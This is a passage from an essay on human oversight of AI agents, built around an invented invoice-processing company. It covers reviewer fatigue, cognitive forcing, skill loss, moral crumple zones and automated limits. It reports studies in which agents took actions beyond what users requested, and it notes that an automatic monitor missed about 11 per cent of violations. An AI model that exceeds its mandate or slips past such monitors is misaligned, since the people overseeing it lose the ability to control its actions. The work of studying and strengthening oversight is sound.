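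### What helps, and how good the evidence is

Sending reviewers fewer requests doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, although *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking tired people more often can be less safe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on every action and blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. Another saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them and blocked 54 per cent. A third wrote their own rules in advance and got about 11 requests each, but blocked only about 40 per cent. All three groups reported a high sense of control. The study took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter much. It therefore doesn't refute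 the case for fewer requests, but it does show that people approve too much even when they are fresh.

Timing may matter as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study. A company could still apply the idea with little effort by showing clerks the most doubtful payments first rather than after 80 routine ones. Half-hour sessions with a change of task in between would fit the old vigilance findings, although checking invoices is less monotonous than watching a display.

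Another remedy is to have reviewers form a view before they see the agent's. The clerk opens the cleaning firm's contract, types in the price she expects, and only then sees the agent's €12,000. This should make her less likely to be swayed by the agent's number, and it leaves a record of what she thought. Experiments support the general approach, called cognitive forcing, mainly for decisions where an AI system makes a single suggestion. It takes extra time, and people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The company could require it for ten of the day's 100 payments, chosen at random.

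Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, and between working with and without the agent. Rotation doesn't depend on people noticing that they are tired. The recommendation is based on general research about fatigue, so how often to rotate is guesswork. Someone who comes back after a week needs time to catch up. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

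To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Each clerk at the invented company could process five invoices a day from start to finish without the agent, which would take 50 minutes at ten minutes per invoice. Clerks could also practice handling rare situations by working through old fraud cases in a test copy of the system. Bainbridge considers classroom teaching a poor substitute because people forget what they have never used. Her argument is based on plant operators, so a company that tries this with agents should use planted errors to check whether it works. Even if it doesn't, clerks who still process invoices can keep the company running while the agent is off.

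Telling reviewers what they missed may help them catch more errors. Halfway through the study in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects before this feedback and 51 per cent after it. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks addressed what could go wrong. Some of the gain may come from practice.

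None of this helps if rejecting an agent's work takes too much effort or counts against the reviewer. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If approving a payment takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with five fields, the screen encourages approval. The company should make both equally easy, and ask for a written reason afterwards if it needs one. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop output targets that punish careful review, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

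### Blame without control

Suppose a clerk has 30 seconds to review each payment and approves one that goes to a fraudster. The trace lists only her name, even though her manager set the pace, the vendor designed a screen that hid the new bank account, and someone else decided that she didn't need training.

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. They absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the organisations that made it likely, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. They are formally responsible for the result but couldn't realistically have prevented it. Bainbridge had already described such jobs in 1983 as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep up the qualities that the responsibility demands.

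Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. They also want companies to have a right to the vendor's records after an incident, and an independent review. The invented company could record the length of the clerk's queue and her target with every approval. An investigator would then see that she had 30 seconds, and could ask who decided that. If the whole team misses most planted errors involving payments to new accounts, the company knows the fault lies in the process and can't credibly blame the next clerk who misses one.

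### Whether automated limits should replace most human review

Because reviewers miss so much, a company might conclude that people should stop reviewing most of what agents do and let software enforce limits instead. Considerable evidence supports this view. In Yan's experiment, the screening model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who then approved 46 per cent of them.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate, which tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions or that it can't assess. For one agent, it cut the share of forbidden effects that took place from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with little disruption to legitimate work. Their best display for human reviewers still let through 24 per cent of forbidden requests. The 5.0 and 24 per cent figures come from different tests, so the gap between them isn't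 a precise measure of the gate's advantage. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* mentions a comparison that is consistent with that advantage, in which the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Bainbridge accepted part of this case long ago. She wrote that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and more accurately than an operator, so the operator can't check it in real time. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement.

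Strict limits are hard to set for work that nobody can specify in advance. Yan's third group could have chosen "allow" or "never" for every rule, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Actions that go beyond the request also aren't always mistakes. Most people in every group approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. They may well have wanted the call, and a strict limit would have blocked it.

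Limits also fail, so somebody has to notice when they do. The monitor behind the automatic gate detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on its summaries is unlikely to find the rest, because the summaries leave out violations the monitor missed. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the stronger claim that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this claim assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes misjudge those needs.

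For the invoice agent, automated limits are the better choice wherever the company can write a rule. Software should compare the bank account with the supplier record, look for duplicates, and stop any invoice that charges more than a readable, valid contract allows. People still need to check whether the cleaners came in December and judge whether a supplier's explanation for an extra charge is believable.

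Those people will then have a harder job. If software stops 15 of the day's 20 wrong payments, the clerks have to find the five that no rule recognised, and they will see errors less often. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. If each review takes three minutes and the new rules let the company cut its daily reviews from 100 to 30, it saves three and a half hours a day. It should spend at least one of those hours having clerks practise the work without the agent and testing them with planted errors of the kinds the rules can't catch.
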